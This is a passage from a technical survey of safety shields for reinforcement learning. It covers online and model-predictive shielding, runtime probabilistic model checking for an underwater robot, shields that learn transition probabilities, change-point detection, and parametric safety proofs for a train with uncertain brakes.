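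Neither rule limits the total risk of a run, but a shield constructed by Heck and colleagues does. It starts by allowing only the safest actions and records what the policy proposes. After each run, it adds a recorded proposal to the list of allowed choices only if the most dangerous policy that the longer list would permit still stays within the total limit.

In a test on a simulated delivery drone with a total risk limit of 0.2, the new shield allowed 54 per cent of the policy's choices, and the drone failed with probability 0.16. A shield that permits only the safest actions allowed 21 per cent. A variant of the relative rule, which limits how much risk an action may add, allowed every choice, and the drone failed with probability 0.24. The new shield still handled about 700 queries a second.

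This list of allowed choices may grow only between runs. In the coin-toss example with two rooms, a shield that updated itself during a run could allow the bad action in whichever room the agent had entered. Every run would then end badly, even though each update would look safe because the list would contain only one bad action.

### Computing in advance or on demand

Könighofer and colleagues timed their Snake shield with horizons from 10 to 29 steps. Up to a horizon of 17, every check took less than a second. At 20, the average was still under a second, but the slowest check took about three seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon. Near 30, the average was more than 10 seconds and the slowest checks took minutes. They assume that a snake spends at least a second in each corridor, so on this map the shield can check 17 steps ahead without delaying the snake.

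A longer horizon includes more crossings, and at each one both snakes can turn in different directions. The length of the snakes made little difference, although the number of possible positions in the whole game grows exponentially with their length. The shield never builds a model of the whole game, so the size of the map matters much less than the number of crossings within reach.

Jansen and colleagues' earlier method checks every situation in advance, which can take hours. They applied it to the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Leaving the dots out of the safety model reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² on the classic map. They also checked each ghost separately and combined the results. Even so, the largest maze, with four ghosts and a horizon of 10, needed 269,426 runs of the model checker and took nearly six hours on one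 processor core. Each run averaged less than a tenth of a second, so the long total was due to the number of situations rather than the difficulty of any one.

The same arithmetic applies to a factory robot. Suppose its map has 5,000 decision states and each takes 10 seconds to check:

- Computing the whole table takes 5,000 × 10 = 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. After each environment change, it takes another 14 hours, during which the robot has to stand still or use the old table.
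- If the robot reaches one junction a minute, it makes 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift. Checking them on demand takes 80 minutes of computing, spread over its time in the corridors. After a change, the next check can use the new model at once.

On-demand checking repeats the work each time the robot returns to a state, unless it stores the result. In this example, it needs less computing than the table if the environment changes more often than about once every ten shifts. In a factory that stays the same for a year, the table needs less computing, and several processors can share the work of preparing it.

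Designers can also prepare checks for only the most dangerous places. Jansen and colleagues simulated forklifts in a warehouse, where most of the danger was near the exit. Without a shield, the learning forklift completed 16 per cent of its training runs. With a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, it completed 31 per cent, and with one at the nearest eight, 71 per cent. Shielding crossings beyond those eight had very little effect.

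### What the agents learned under the shield

The first Snake agent used a simple form of reinforcement learning, and the only information it received was the distance to the next apple. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, it never lost a training game through a collision. In 100 games with each trained policy, the agent that trained and played with the shield won 96, and the one that did both without it won 54. This is good evidence for the shield, but a more capable agent would have needed less help, because this one could not perceive its opponent and so could not learn to avoid it.

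The researchers therefore trained neural networks that received the whole map, both snakes and the apples. One agent earned its rewards mainly by eating apples, and a more reckless one also earned them by cutting off its opponent. Each trained for 270,000 steps in four ways: without a shield, with an ordinary shield, and with two "informed" shields, which also penalize the agent 100 points for each action they block. One informed shield was strict, with an absolute limit of 0.01 on the risk of a crash, and the other was lenient, with a limit of 0.5.

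During training, the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded ones. The results were different when the researchers removed the shield. These are the reckless agent's wins in 1,000 games after training:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, limit 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, limit 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
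| Informed shield, limit 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

With a shield in place, all four policies played about equally well and lost only when the opponent finished its apples first. Without a shield, the policy that had trained without one played best by a wide margin. In most of the experiments, the policies that had trained with a shield also crashed more often once it was removed.

An unshielded agent learns to avoid crashes by losing points when it crashes. An ordinary shield prevents the crash, so the agent never receives the penalty and can value a blocked turn as highly as any other. The informed shields were meant to supply the missing penalty. They helped, especially the strict one, which also markedly reduced crashes by the apple-eating agent. However, the reckless agent still did worse than with unshielded training. The researchers suspect the timing of the penalty is the cause. An unshielded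 agent loses points immediately after the move that caused the crash, whereas an informed shield penalises a turn that might lead to a crash several steps later. This makes it harder for the agent to learn which moves are actually fatal.

Other researchers accept this dependence and keep the shield on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to rely on its safety filter and perform badly without it, but says this is not a problem if the filter stays in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to choose actions that the filter will not override. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a filter need not reduce the best performance that a safe policy can reach.

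A policy trained under a shield has little experience of avoiding dangerous turns, so keeping the shield on is not enough if its safety model goes out of date, as the old table did on the wet floor. Könighofer and colleagues did not test this case, but their results suggest that a policy trained without a shield, in a simulator where crashes do no harm, would do better if the shield failed.

### Late answers, short horizons and changed opponents

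Online shielding has no upper limit on its computing time, so the snake may reach a crossing before the check has finished and have to wait. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend the method where decisions are usually further apart than the time a check takes. The F1/10 car's anytime algorithm, by contrast, nearly always produced at least a coarse answer by its deadline. Online shielding also requires that waiting be safe. A forklift can stop at a crossing, but stopping in a narrow corridor may cause a collision if another vehicle is coming towards it. The method would not suit a controller that acts 20 times a second, because if every state requires a decision, there is almost no time to compute and the model of the near future becomes too large.

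A short horizon can let the agent enter a trap. In Jansen and colleagues' smallest Pac-Man maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four, the player never won. The ten-step horizon was too short to prevent the ghosts from surrounding the player. The shield often kept the player alive for longer, which raised the average score, but by the time the danger came within the horizon, there was no good move left. Könighofer and colleagues advise a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring crossings, so that the check covers at least the next decision, but this would not rule out a slower encirclement.

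Checking each ghost separately may have made this worse. The lowest risk for one ghost assumes the best escape from that ghost, which may lead straight to another. The combined risk estimate can therefore be lower than the true risk of any route.

An on-demand check always starts from the current positions, but its probabilities may be out of date. The next check takes a closed corridor into account if someone has marked it on the map, but it does not account for a change in the opponent's habits. Suppose the opponent in the earlier example now goes left only one time in ten. The true risks are then 0.05 for turning left and 0.09 for turning right, but the shield still calculates 0.15 and 0.07, so it wrongly ranks turning right as safer. Repeating the check after the opponent has turned corrects this error, but not the errors about its later turns. To correct those, the system would have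 to learn the new probabilities from observation.

### Model predictive shielding

A machine that has to act at every step can use less computation by checking a single path into the future. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a shield that checks only whether a backup controller could still rescue the machine after the proposed action. The shield simulates that action and then up to N steps of the backup controller. If the simulated machine safely reaches a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as a walking robot standing still, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

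The computing time grows only linearly with N. If the check takes too long, the shield can use the backup controller, as Black-Box Simplex falls back on its stored plan. Online shielding has no such safe fallback when its check finishes late. The backup controller can itself be a neural network, because the shield tests it again at each step.

Model predictive shielding gives the agent less choice. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), the first paper on the online shielding method, points out that model predictive shielding switches to another policy, while the online shield evaluates every option before the agent reaches a decision and lets it choose any that passes.

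Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole. The shield looked 100 steps ahead. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe even without a shield and travelled farther than with one. In runs of 1,000 steps, the learned policy spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while the shielded one stayed safe throughout. The cart and pole obeyed the same equations in the longer runs, although Bastani presents this as a change in the environment. The test shows the shield can protect a policy in situations the policy was not trained for, as long as the safety model is still correct. The safety proof does not strictly cover this cart, because part of the calculation used an approximation of its equations.

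A backup controller that simply stops the machine can prevent it from finishing its task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that heads for its goal, stops in front of an obstacle, and then tries the same route again. In some of the paper's tests, the standard shield stepped in more often as training went on, because the policy learned to take the direct route and the shield kept stopping it.

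When a proposed action fails the check, the dynamic version uses a planner to search five steps ahead for the actions that bring the most reward. The planner considers only states from which the backup controller could still rescue the robot, and it uses the learned policy's estimates for what happens after those five steps. If it finds no plan, the backup controller takes over. During training, the agent receives a large penalty for the rejected action and also learns from the action the planner chose, so it gets an example of what to do instead, which Snake's informed shields did not provide.

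In eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the dynamic shield intervened 24.7 times per run on average, compared with 124.1 for the standard one. The difference was largest in a task where the robot must pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. In one version of that task, the robot earned an average reward of 13.0 with the dynamic shield and −0.9 with the standard one. Banerjee and colleagues did not report how the policies behaved without a shield, so fewer interventions do not prove that the agents had learned to be safe on their own.

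Planning took 0.4 seconds per step whenever the shield stepped in, too long for a robot that acts ten times a second. The program was unoptimised and ran on a single core, so faster code would help, but the computation needed for a thorough search grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses a similar idea in grid worlds. If the policy would become unsafe within the next few steps, the shield simulates the nearby states, including its own corrections, and recalculates which safe action is best. Looking a few steps ahead was sometimes enough to find the best route, even when conditions differed from those in training and the agent was not retrained.

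Both Bastani's shield and the dynamic version require a model that predicts the next state exactly. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), a robust version for environments with chance events simulates many possible outcomes and gives a probability of recovery instead of a guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies the recovery check to a model that is learned from data and includes a margin of uncertainty with each prediction.

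## Updating probabilities from observations: an underwater robot and a learning shield

The online shield for Snake calculates new risks at every crossing, but it never revises its probabilities for the opponent's turns. Runtime quantitative verification adds such revisions. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) describes it as a loop. The system observes its surroundings and re-estimates the probabilities in its safety model. A model checker then tests whether the updated model meets the requirements. If it violates any of them, the system looks for a configuration that satisfies them all and switches to it.

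Their example is a medical-assistance program that relies on services from outside suppliers. One service analyses a patient's data, and some results lead the program to call another service, which raises an alarm. One requirement is that the probability of a failed alarm after a request for analysis must not exceed 0.005. That probability is

P = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x

Here y is the probability that the analysis fails, 0.12 is the share of completed analyses that call for an alarm, and x is the probability that the alarm fails. With y = 0.0015 and x = 0.04, P is 0.0048. If observations raise the estimate of x to 0.042, P rises to 0.00503, and the program has to find another alarm service.

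The loop can also detect a violation before it does harm. Patients can request an alarm without an analysis. If those alarms begin to fail, the estimate of x rises, and the check may show that the requirement no longer holds before any analysis has led to a failed alarm.

### Cheaper ways to check again

Calinescu and colleagues found the overhead of repeated model checking acceptable for small and medium-sized systems. For larger ones, engineers can do part of the checking in advance or reuse earlier results.

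The formula for P is an example of parametric model checking, which Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli developed for use during operation in *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011). Before deployment, a program derives a formula in which the uncertain probabilities remain as symbols. This takes about as long as an ordinary check. During operation, the system only inserts the current estimates, which takes negligible time however large the model is. But the formula depends on the model's structure, so a system that rearranges its own components may need a new formula for each arrangement, as Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues point out in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019).

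Incremental model checking reuses the results that a change does not affect. It divides an MDP into groups of states within which each state can reach every other. Suppose a robot works on three floors of a building and can only travel down between them. If a corridor on the middle floor gets slippery, the model checker recalculates the results for the top and middle floors. The results for the bottom floor still hold, because the robot can't get from there to the corridor. Calinescu and colleagues report that this method cut checking time by up to a factor of about 100. The saving is smaller when the change affects most of the model.

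Caching stores the result of each check with the probabilities it used. If the robot rounds its estimated probability of a skid up to the next hundredth, it needs at most 101 checks, and on a floor that alternates between wet and dry it soon needs no new ones. Lookahead uses idle time to check values that are likely to come next. If the estimate has risen from 0.10 to 0.14, the robot can check 0.15 and 0.16 before it needs them. Both methods lose their advantage when many probabilities change together, because the same combination rarely comes up twice.

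Total checking time depends on the number of configurations as well as the time per check. Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces*, studied wireless sensor networks that adjust their transmission power and routes. A network with 15 nodes had 216 possible configurations, and one with 37 nodes had 4,096. At a tenth of a second each, checking all 4,096 would take nearly seven minutes. The researchers trained a neural network to predict which configurations would meet the goals, and the system analysed only those, with a negligible effect on how well the sensor network met its goals. Because the system still checks the configurations predicted to be good, a wrong prediction can make it miss a good configuration but not accept a bad one.

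However a system saves time, it must have the new result before relying on it. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues require the system to finish updating its safety argument before it begins any operation that the old argument does not cover.

### An underwater robot with uncertain rates

*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to a simulated underwater robot at an offshore wind farm. The robot inspects the chains that hold floating turbines in place. If marine growth hides a chain, the robot can clean it with a water jet. An attempt may succeed, fail, or cause catastrophic damage to the chain or the robot. After a failure, the robot can try again or move on.

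The robot learns how often events occur, and its planner uses model checking to compare every available plan. This is not reinforcement learning, but a reinforcement learning agent could use the same estimates in its safety model.

Cleaning takes a variable amount of time, so the researchers use a continuous-time Markov chain. Each transition has a rate, which is the average number of times it would occur per hour. If the rates out of a state add up to r, the system leaves that state within t hours with probability 1 − e^(−rt), and the probability that a particular transition is the one that occurs is its rate divided by r. For example, if a cleaning attempt succeeds at a rate of 1.5 per hour and fails at a rate of 0.5, it ends within an hour with probability 1 − e^(−2), or 86 per cent. The probability that it ends in success, however long it takes, is 1.5/2, or 75 per cent.

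The model uses a range for each uncertain rate because a single estimate would hide how little is known about it. The model checker PRISM-PSY then calculates a range for each result. Zhao and colleagues use different estimators for failed cleaning attempts, which happen regularly, and for catastrophic damage, which should never happen.

### Estimating regular failures

For regular events, the estimator combines observations with a prior, an estimate made before the mission. If the prior rate is λ₀ and engineers trust it as much as t₀ hours of observation, then after n events in t hours the new estimate is

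λ = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Suppose experts put the failure rate between 0.2 and 0.4 per hour and consider this prior worth 10 hours of data. The robot then records 6 failures in 10 hours:

- The lower end becomes (10 × 0.2 + 6) / (10 + 10) = 0.40.
- The upper end becomes (10 × 0.4 + 6) / (10 + 10) = 0.50.

The range is now half as wide, but the observed rate of 0.6 failures per hour lies outside it because the prior still counts for as much as the data. If failures continued at this rate for 90 hours in total, the range would be 0.56 to 0.58, closer to the observed rate but still below it.

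Engineers can also give a range for how much they trust the prior. If the prior is worth between 5 and 20 hours, the same 6 failures give a range of 0.33 to 0.53. The lower end uses 20 hours, which gives the low prior more influence, and the upper end uses 5 hours.

Zhao and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated events with a true rate of 3. When the prior range included the true rate, the estimates narrowed towards it. When the prior was wrong and the engineers had given it a lot of weight, the estimator needed many more observations to correct it.

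### Estimating accidents that have not happened

When no accidents have been observed, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and experts can rarely justify a detailed one. The estimator for rare events therefore needs only a few statements, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the rate is at most 0.001 per hour". Many priors fit such a statement, so the estimator computes the lowest and highest estimates that any of them could give after t hours without an accident.

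For one statement, with probability θ that the rate is at most ε, the lowest estimate is zero. The highest is below

ε + (1 − θ) · e^(εt − 1) / (θt)

until t reaches 1/ε, and from then on the limit stays at ε/θ. With θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this gives the following limits:

| Hours without an accident | Upper limit on the estimated rate per hour |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.0011 |

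The first hours without an accident rule out very high rates, so the limit falls quickly. After 1,000 hours, more time without an accident does not lower the limit, because the experts did not distinguish between rates below 0.001.

The theorem guarantees only that these ranges contain the estimates that the permitted priors would give, though Zhao and colleagues describe them as containing the true rate. If the true rate were 0.01, the robot would still have a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 hours without an accident, and its upper limit would then be 0.0015, far below the true rate. The ranges account for the arbitrary choice among priors that fit the experts' statement, but they can still miss the true rate if the experts are too confident or the robot has been lucky.

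### From a range of rates to a choice of plan

Suppose the range of 0.40 to 0.50 is for the hourly rate of failed cleaning attempts, the success rate is known to be 1.5 per hour, and the robot has enough energy for two attempts. If we ignore the very small chance of damage, an attempt succeeds with probability 1.5 / (1.5 + λ), where λ is the failure rate.

| | Failure rate per hour | One attempt succeeds | At least one of two succeeds |
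|---|---|---|---|
| Before the observations | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.79 to 0.88 | 0.956 to 0.986 |
| After the observations | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.75 to 0.79 | 0.938 to 0.956 |

If the mission requires a 95 per cent chance of success, the plan meets that requirement before the observations for every rate in the range. Afterwards, it meets the requirement for only some rates in the range, so a robot that plans for the worst case rejects it.

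The simulated mission involved six chains. The probability of catastrophic failure had to stay at or below 5 per cent, and the expected energy use could not exceed what was left in the battery. The robot chose a plan that cleaned the most chains while meeting both requirements. It checked the plans again before every cleaning attempt.

At chain 3, the robot had eight plans that began with cleaning that chain and differed in which later chains they included. All eight met the requirements, so it chose the one that cleaned the most chains. Its first attempt to clean chain 3 failed, which used energy and changed the estimates, and seven plans still met the requirements. Five did after a second failure, and the third attempt succeeded. The robot also skipped one chain during the run. This shows how observations change the plan, but a single simulated mission is little evidence of how often the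 robot would avoid damage.

The researchers timed the checks in ten runs. PRISM-PSY took nearly all the time, while the estimators and the final choice of plan took almost none. The time varied little between runs but grew exponentially with the number of chains left, because each chain doubles the number of plans. There were 64 plans at the first chain and 32 at the second. The researchers considered this reasonable for a six-chain mission, but with twelve chains the robot would start with 4,096 plans.

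### A shield that learns while the agent trains

The underwater robot starts with expert estimates and a planner that does not learn. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues estimate an MDP's transition probabilities while a reinforcement learning agent trains in it. The agent learns its policy, and the shield learns which actions to block:

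1. The program counts how often each action in each state has led to each possible next state.
2. After every 1,000 training episodes, it estimates the transition probabilities from these counts and computes a new shield with the model checker PRISM.
3. The shield allows an action if, in the worst case within the estimated ranges, the agent could still keep the risk over the next 100 steps to 5 per cent or less.
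4. If no action passes, the shield allows the safest action and any whose risk is within one percentage point of it.
5. In 5 per cent of steps, the agent ignores the shield and takes a random action.

The counts remain valid after a policy update, but the update changes which states new data come from, so the agent may enter states with very few observations.

The researchers compare three estimators. The first gives a single value for each probability. The second, called PAC for "probably approximately correct", puts a margin around the observed share:

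margin = √( ln(2/δ′) / 2n )

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state, and δ′ is the permitted chance of error for one transition. If the whole model has 100 uncertain transitions and a permitted chance of error of 0.1, δ′ is 0.001. The margin is then 0.195 after 100 observations and 0.062 after 1,000. The third estimator, LUI ("linearly updating intervals"), starts with a prior range and updates it much as the underwater robot updates its failure rates.

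At the dry junction, suppose the robot has gone left 100 times and skidded 10 times. With the researchers' settings and a LUI prior range from almost 0 to almost 1, the estimators would give these results:

| Estimator | Chance of a skid | Highest risk of going left | Verdict with a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single value | 0.16 | 0.032 | Allows left |
| LUI | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.036 | Allows left |
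| PAC | 0 to 0.30 | 0.059 | Blocks left |

The single value is above the observed 0.10 because this estimator starts with equal probabilities for all outcomes. Only PAC has a guarantee for a limited amount of data. With the researchers' settings, all its ranges contain the true probabilities with 90 per cent confidence. The other two approach the true values only as the number of visits to every transition grows without limit. The researchers use LUI by default, so their main results do not have the PAC guarantee.

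Even with PAC, the guarantee does not cover all of training. The shield does not account for risk from earlier steps, and it still allows an action when none meets the limit. The agent also sometimes bypasses the shield and takes a random action, which has a 99 per cent chance of happening at least once in an episode of 100 steps.

### What the learning shield achieved

Brorholt and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments and repeated each experiment 100 times. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road on which it may slip at any of 100 steps. Without a shield, the trained agent had a 40.1 per cent chance of an unsafe episode. With the learning shield, this chance fell to zero, and the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

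In another environment, the agent must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. An agent trained without a shield had a 99.2 per cent probability of ending up in the well. The learning shield reduced this to about 4 per cent. With a shield given the true probabilities, the figure was 4.5 per cent, but the agent earned an average reward of 19.86, compared with 8.27 with the learning shield. Having to estimate the probabilities therefore reduced the agent's reward by more than half at about the same level of risk.

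The results were weaker in an aircraft environment, where another plane changes altitude at random. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, above the shield's 5 per cent limit. The shield had not collected enough data about the other plane and mostly had to use its rule for states where no action passes its safety check.

The shield's caution contributed to this. The agent first found an imperfect route and used it often, which narrowed the ranges along that route. Less familiar routes kept wide ranges and looked more dangerous, even if they were safer. A cautious shield doesn't distinguish actions known to be dangerous from actions the agent has hardly tried, which is why the agent takes random steps. In two of the environments, the agent missed better routes when even its random actions had to pass the shield. Random steps do little harm in a simulator, but one could make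 a real robot fall if it is near a staircase.

More frequent updates did not reliably help. In the aircraft environment, updating the shield every 250 episodes led to an unsafe probability of 12.9 per cent, while updating it every 2,000 episodes led to 7.0 per cent. In another environment, more frequent updates gave a higher reward. A new shield changes which actions the agent can take, so the agent has to adapt its policy, and rewards dropped for a while after some updates.

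The horizon had a clearer effect. On the two roads, a shield with a horizon of 75 steps or less let the agent take the dangerous road, with the same 40.1 per cent risk as without a shield. In the gravity environment, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the unsafe probability from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

All of these results assume a static environment with known transitions. The shield adapts as its probability estimates improve, while the environment itself stays the same. Better estimates cannot account for a transition missing from the model, which would require a change to the model's structure.

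### Old data after a change

The junction example shows how long outdated observations can mislead a shield. Suppose the robot has gone left on the dry floor 1,000 times and skidded on 100 of those occasions. With the PAC margin from the earlier example, the shield's upper estimate of the skid probability is 0.16. The shield blocks "left" when this estimate exceeds 0.25.

Now the floor gets wet, and the true chance of a skid rises to 0.4. After 100 more passes with 40 skids, the overall share of skids is 140 out of 1,100, or 0.13, and the upper estimate is only 0.19. The margin has shrunk slightly, although the true value is far outside the range. The shield will block "left" only after about 500 passes on the wet floor, including about 200 skids.

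The 90 per cent confidence holds only for a fixed MDP, so it does not apply here. The underwater robot's rate estimates have a similar weakness, because their formula also weights last year's failures the same as today's.

### Forgetting old observations

Engineers can limit the influence of old data by keeping only the most recent observations or by reducing the weight of each one as it ages. The table shows how the first method would work at the junction if skids occurred exactly as often as expected:

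| Observations kept | Upper estimate on the dry floor | Wet passes before the shield blocks left |
|---|---|---|
| All, starting with 1,000 dry passes | 0.16 | About 500 |
| The last 500 | 0.19 | About 105 |
| The last 200 | 0.24 | About 9 |
| The last 100 | 0.30 | None, because it already blocks left on the dry floor |

If the shield keeps 200 observations, 23 skids instead of the expected 20 would be enough for it to block "left" on the dry floor. Keeping 500 makes such false alarms rare, but the robot then makes about 100 passes on the wet floor before the shield reacts.

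Forgetting also weakens the guarantee. After a sudden change, the last 500 observations include both dry and wet passes, so the stated confidence does not apply until the robot has made 500 passes on the wet floor. If the change is gradual and engineers know how fast it can be, they can restore the guarantee by widening the margin. For example, if the chance of a skid changes by at most 0.0001 per pass, the average over the last 500 passes differs from the current value by at most 0.025. Adding this to the upper estimate on the dry floor gives 0.21, which is still low enough to allow "left". The guarantee now depends on the assumed limit on the rate of change, which a burst pipe would exceed.

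Forgetting old data increases the experts' influence on the underwater robot's estimate. If the robot keeps only the last 10 hours of data and the experts' prior has the same weight as 10 hours of data, the prior counts for half of the estimate however long the mission lasts.

Forgetting can also make a shield block an action permanently. Once the shield blocks "left", the robot collects no more data about it. If observations expire with age, the range for "left" widens and the action looks even riskier. The floor may dry within an hour, but the robot can discover this only through another sensor, a person, or a deliberate test.

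### Detecting the change

Change-point detection keeps all the data while the environment appears stable and discards the old data when recent observations no longer fit. Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues developed it in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020) because Bayesian estimators react slowly to sudden changes and then give inaccurate ranges. They combined a detector with an estimator that uses ranges for its priors, and in their experiments this handled a wide variety of sudden changes effectively.

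The monitor that raises an alarm after eight skids in twenty passes can serve as a simple detector. If it counts passes in separate groups of 20, each group on the dry floor has a 0.04 per cent chance of a false alarm, or about 2 per cent over 1,000 passes. On the wet floor, each group has a 58 per cent chance of raising the alarm, so detection takes about 34 passes on average. If the chance of a skid rises only to 0.3, which is still above the shield's limit, detection takes about 88 passes on average.

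After an alarm, the robot discards the old data and starts again. After 20 new observations, the PAC margin is still 0.44, so the shield blocks "left" until the robot has more evidence. A false alarm has the same effect, so the robot loses a good route for a while, but it is no less safe as long as the other actions are safe. A missed change is worse, because the shield keeps using a narrow range around the wrong value.

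The original confidence level therefore holds only while no change has gone undetected. To make a claim about the whole period of operation, engineers also need limits on how long detection can take and how much harm the robot could do in that time. At the junction, going left on the wet floor has a 0.08 probability of causing a fall, so 34 passes would cause nearly three falls on average. A detector that needs 34 passes is useful if a fall delays the robot by a few minutes, but not if a fall destroys it.

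Neither method works well for catastrophic damage. If the underwater robot's accident rate rises tenfold, the robot may observe nothing unusual until the first accident. Discarding old accident-free hours makes its estimate more cautious but does not detect the change. The robot would have to monitor something that changes earlier and happens more often, such as near misses, strong currents or failed cleaning attempts. Engineers would also need evidence that these predict accidents.

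## Proving safety once for all parameter values: a train with unknown brakes

Brorholt and colleagues' learning shield has to rerun a model checker whenever its estimates change. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, avoid this by proving a control rule safe for every possible value of an unknown quantity. Their main example is a simulated train that has to stop before a fixed point, although its exact braking strength is unknown. During operation, the system measures the train's acceleration, calculates the weakest braking that fits the measurements, and inserts this number into the rule without needing a new proof.

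### A proof about continuous motion

A train's position and speed can take any value within a range, so engineers cannot list its states in a table without rounding them. Differential dynamic logic avoids the rounding. It is a logic for proving statements about programs that control continuous motion, and it combines program steps, such as choosing an acceleration, with the differential equations that describe how the machine then moves. A safety statement usually has this form:

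Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

Here Ctrl is the controller's choice, Plant is the motion that follows, and the star stands for any number of repetitions. The formula means that if the system starts in a state satisfying Init, it will satisfy Safe after any number of rounds, whichever permitted choices the controller makes. Engineers write the proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step and can find many of them itself. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists uses of its predecessor, KeYmaera, on European Train Control System protocols, surgical robots and aircraft collision avoidance.

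In the simplest train model, the train is at position x with speed v and must not pass point e. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking. The brakes slow the train by at least b, the guaranteed braking rate. The rule for accelerating follows from the stopping distance:

1. If the train accelerates for a full period, it travels vT + AT²/2 and reaches the speed v + AT.
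2. From that speed, it needs up to (v + AT)²/(2b) to stop.
3. It may therefore accelerate only if x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) ≤ e.

The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every round preserves. Here the invariant is x + v²/(2b) ≤ e, which means that the train can still stop in time. The left-hand side changes at the rate v(1 + v′/b), where v′ is the acceleration. Braking makes v′ equal to −b or lower, so the left-hand side cannot grow. Accelerating makes it grow, but the rule has already checked that it will not exceed e by the end of the period. The argument resembles the one for Black-Box Simplex, which always keeps a safe plan in reserve, but uses a formula instead of a simulated plan.

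### From a proof to a check at every step

The rule can serve directly as a runtime check, since the computer only has to insert the current position and speed. For more complicated models, *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) automatically derives such a check, called a monitor, from a verified model and proves the monitor correct. For a 13-variable model of the European Train Control System, the monitor is a formula with 153 arithmetic and logical operators, which a computer can evaluate in a small fraction of a millisecond.

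ModelPlex can produce a controller monitor, which checks whether the model permits a command, and a model monitor, which checks whether the machine then moved as the model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the difference with a simulated water tank whose controller adjusts the flow every two seconds. If the tank has room for one more litre, the controller may let in at most half a litre per second. In the simulation, the controller monitor caught a command for too much water before the valve opened. Later, an unexpected inflow began. Every command was still correct, so the controller monitor detected nothing, but the model monitor raised an alarm at the next check, after the extra water had entered the tank. The tank stayed safe because the inflow was small. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system can differ from the model without limit.

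The program that evaluates the formula can also contain errors. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the chain of proofs to the executable program and test the resulting controller and monitors on robot hardware.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) use these monitors as a shield for a learning agent, a method they call justified speculative control. As long as the model monitor finds no mismatch, the agent may choose only among actions that the controller monitor accepts. After a mismatch, the agent may choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe.

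The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states. The policy trained with the monitors never crashed, while the one trained without them crashed from 10,492 states (82 per cent). But the monitored policy fell so far behind that it lost the leading car from 96 per cent of the starting states. The proof ensured only safety, and with such a simple learning method neither policy drove well. When the researchers moved the cars slightly closer together in 5 per cent of steps, contrary to the model, the monitored policy crashed from only five states. This result is encouraging for small, occasional errors in the model, but the experiment did not test lasting ones.

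### Leaving the braking rate open

Fulton and Platzer's method needs a fixed model. Engineers who do not know how well a train brakes must therefore assume the worst, so the train has to start braking early on every trip. Feng and colleagues instead keep the braking parameter b as a symbol in the proof. The train's controller then substitutes the best value justified at each moment.

In their model, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration the controller commands and θ and φ are unknown constants. θ describes how strongly the train responds, and φ is a constant push or drag. If the strongest braking command is −B, the guaranteed braking rate is

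b = (lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

Suppose B is 1 metre per second squared and the engineers know at first only that θ is at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.2, so b is 0.5. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.1, b rises to 0.8. For a train at 20 metres per second that wants to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared for one second, the rule gives these distances:

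| Guaranteed braking rate b | Clear track needed to accelerate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 461.5 metres |
| 0.8 | 296 metres |
| 1.0 | 241 metres |

The measurements save the train about 165 metres without a new proof. Feng and colleagues require engineers to show that a tighter bound can only make the invariant easier to satisfy. Otherwise, a train that was safe under the old bound could be unsafe under the new one.

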